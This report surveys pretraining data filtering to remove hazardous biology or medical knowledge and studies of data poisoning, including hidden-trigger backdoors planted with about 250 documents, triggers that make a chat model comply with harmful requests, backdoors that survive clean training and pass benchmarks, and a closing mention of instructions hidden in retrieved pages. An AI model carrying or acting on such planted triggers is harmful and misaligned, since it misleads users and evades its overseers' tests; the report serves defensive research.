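A developer can keep knowledge of a technical subject largely out of a model by removing that subject from the corpus, and the gap can last through a good deal of later training. Filtering works less well against undesirable behavior such as toxic language, and a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. Text planted by an attacker is harder to keep out, since a few hundred documents can change how a model behaves and the developer does not know what to look for. Knowing where each document came from helps, and this is easier with a hospital's notes than with text from the web.

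### Training the same model without one subject

Filtering experiments isolate the effect of restricting a corpus unusually well. Researchers train the same model twice, once on the full corpus and once with a single subject removed, so nearly all the difference between the two models comes from the missing text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist text. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, so they went through the remaining text slightly more than once.

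The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the web documents passed this stage. In the second, a small language model trained on labelled examples judged each flagged document in context, because a news report about an outbreak can contain the same terms as a laboratory method. Together, the two stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

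The team combined the stages in two ways. The strong filter was the cruder one, since it skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document:

| Filter | Web documents removed | Specialist documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 9.36% (blocklist only) |
| Weak | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 4.96% (both stages) |

The team tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The questions are not dangerous in themselves. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice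 version, but their scores on reading, common sense and 53 subjects outside biology hardly changed.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the subject and had it suppressed after pretraining.

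Harmless fine-tuning is more common, and the difference there was just as clear. Circuit breaking, a suppression method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models regained none of the missing knowledge. An organisation that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident, although it may still weaken the model's refusals.

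Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is a modest barrier to a determined attacker, since it took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text would be harder to obtain than the computing power, because the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were fairly weak and had no chat training, and nobody has published an equally thorough test on a leading general model.

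### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without a particular paper's abstract but easy with it. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods worked better together than either alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

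A filtered model with web search could therefore recover much of what the developer removed, at least for questions answered in a single document. Longer tasks may be different, because human experts are better than novices at finding and judging sources in their own field, and the same might be true of models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no direct test of this in large models.

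The same weakness can be useful when a company keeps control of its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a library of documents on the removed subject and withhold it from everyone else. This applies retrieval with permission checks to dangerous knowledge instead of confidential records. The restriction would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can attach their own library.

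### Removing tokens instead of documents

Useful and unwanted material often occur in the same document. An article about hydroponic farming, for example, might mention food poisoning from *E. coli*. A document-level filter must keep or remove the whole article, but a token-level filter can remove only the medical phrase.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two methods by trying to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. The researchers chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

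Token filtering did less unintended harm. When the two methods made models equally bad at predicting medical papers, the models trained on token-filtered data were better at predicting biology papers.

The team expressed the effect as a slowdown in learning:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. An unfiltered model could have matched the token-removal model in medicine with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance.

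Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Biology scores probably fell because medical text also helps a model with biology. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of one subject should expect to lose some knowledge of closely related subjects.

Filtering also affected how easily the models learned to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but was not noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would make it useless as an assistant.

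The results depend on accurate labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model worse at everything else.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical text from the training data, but during pretraining they periodically adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. An attacker would then have needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a model with 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one.

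### When filtering fails

Developers of general models now routinely filter their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing harmful content and personal data before pretraining. But published descriptions often omit how much text a company removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a weak result comes from the method itself or from applying it too lightly.

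This problem affects the main contrary result. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, report that one use of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The result comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had filtered the corpus for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, whose biology data had not been halved. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two models did about equally well.

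This comparison of two OpenAI models is weak evidence against filtering. Halving a large amount of biology text still leaves a large amount, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed every document that its blocklist flagged. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having less biology text. Still, it suggests that merely reducing a subject's share of the corpus may achieve little.

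Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and that it has failed for some narrower scientific topics and for general behaviour such as toxicity. A likely reason is that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but can be rude without any specific knowledge. Some models trained on less toxic text were easier to trick into giving harmful answers, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

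Some knowledge is also too useful to remove. Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it, and it is unclear whether any filter could separate the two uses. Filters have to work in every language and on images as well as text. A developer may discover a gap in the filter only after a long training run, and would then have to repeat the training to fix it.

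Filtering may also stop getting more effective as models grow. Larger models learn more from each example, so a very large one might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. Rathi and Radford saw no sign of this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse at larger sizes.

Results also differ between kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins, fine-tuning reversed the effect of filtering at relatively low cost. The paper therefore recommends controlling who can obtain the model or the data, as well as filtering.

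### How much planted text is enough?

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a corpus to make the trained model misbehave. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack by adding AI-written false medical text to the Pile, a public dataset used to train GPT-Neo. NYU Langone, the team's institution, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

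Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, so a hospital that chose a model by its exam scores could have picked one of them. The team then checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. False text can also enter a corpus without an attacker. TechSpot notes that existing corpora already include medical misinformation from the web.

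In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens. If an attack's success depended on its share of the corpus, attackers would need more text as corpora grew, and the largest models would be the safest.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this reasoning fails for hidden triggers. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus. The documents were designed to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

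The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share that would be of four corpora. Souly and colleagues tested the middle two:

| Corpus | Total tokens | Planted share | One planted token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private dataset | 300 million | 0.14% | 700 |
| Standard corpus for the smallest model tested | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
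| Standard corpus for the largest model tested | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |
| Olmo 3's corpus | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% | 14 million |

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted examples that made a chat model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked.

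Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour would need more documents, or whether the effect would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a finished assistant.

The share of planted text matters when there is no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on corpora with planted comments that promoted one of two alternatives. A small model trained on clean text preferred the promoted alternative 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when planted comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. A likely reason the share matters here is that ordinary text also discusses the two alternatives and counteracts the planted comments, whereas a rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in clean text.

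General damage from corrupted text also depends on its share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fits it with a power law:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share of the tokens, and damage is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts clean text. The constants C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the corrupted share would do ten times as much damage. A large and mostly sound corpus therefore offers some protection against ordinary errors.

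### Is a small curated corpus safer?

A small corpus is not safer because of its size. If 250 planted documents are enough in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, there is no reason to expect them to fail in one of 300 million. NYUTron's training made repeated passes over its corpus, so the model would have trained on any planted note 96 times. These experiments did not test whether repeating one document has the same effect as planting several, but repetition is unlikely to help the defender.

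The advantage of a curated corpus is known provenance, meaning a record of where each document came from and who changed it. Almost anyone can publish a web page, but to plant a clinical note, an attacker would need access to the hospital's record system, through a staff member or by breaking in. The system normally logs who wrote each note and when. If the hospital later discovers that someone misused an account, it can find every note from that account, remove them and retrain the model.

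This advantage comes from narrowing the source of the data rather than its subject. A company controls the system that stores its email, whatever the emails are about. A hospital that trains on PubMed papers cannot check how researchers produced each one.

Knowing where a document came from does not guarantee that it is true. Bridgewater knew which contractors had labelled its documents, but many of the labels were wrong. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data. Hospital records also contain text from outside the hospital, such as letters from other clinics and messages from patients.

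Few organisations can make up for these gaps by reading the whole corpus. At one note a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 60 years to read NYUTron's 7.25 million pretraining notes. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples is small enough to check by hand, and worth checking because a few hundred bad examples can be enough to harm the model.

### What a specialised model inherits from its base

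Developers who start from a general model know the source of only the text they add. That model may already have learned false claims or hidden triggers from the web, and a hospital cannot remove them by carefully selecting which of its own notes to add. This is one reason Khlaaf and colleagues want military systems kept separate from commercial models.

Further training on clean data may weaken what an attacker planted, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, additional clean pretraining slowly reduced the effect. In the propaganda experiment, training the models to follow instructions removed most of the planted preference. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a behaviour tied to a trigger survived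 later training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such a trigger. The poisoned models in that experiment scored within one point of the clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining and almost never showed the poisoned behavior without the trigger. A hospital could run thousands of its own cases through a poisoned model and see nothing unusual.

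The base developer's filter also affects any specialised model built on the base model. OpenAI says it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. EdgeRunner 20B, a military model built on the smaller version of gpt-oss, may therefore know less about some biological threats that army medics need to recognise. The comparison with o4-mini suggests that any gap could be small.

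Pretraining only on documents of known origin, as the NYU team did with NYUTron, avoids these problems, but few organisations have enough text of their own. For the rest, a base model with a published corpus, such as Olmo 3, is the safer choice. Its users can search the corpus again whenever researchers discover a new attack, although they cannot recognise every planted document in advance.

Even a perfectly clean corpus protects only the model's weights. If the system retrieves documents, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the system will later read. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says this risk is often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems already in use, and recommends isolating retrieved content and checking where it came from.
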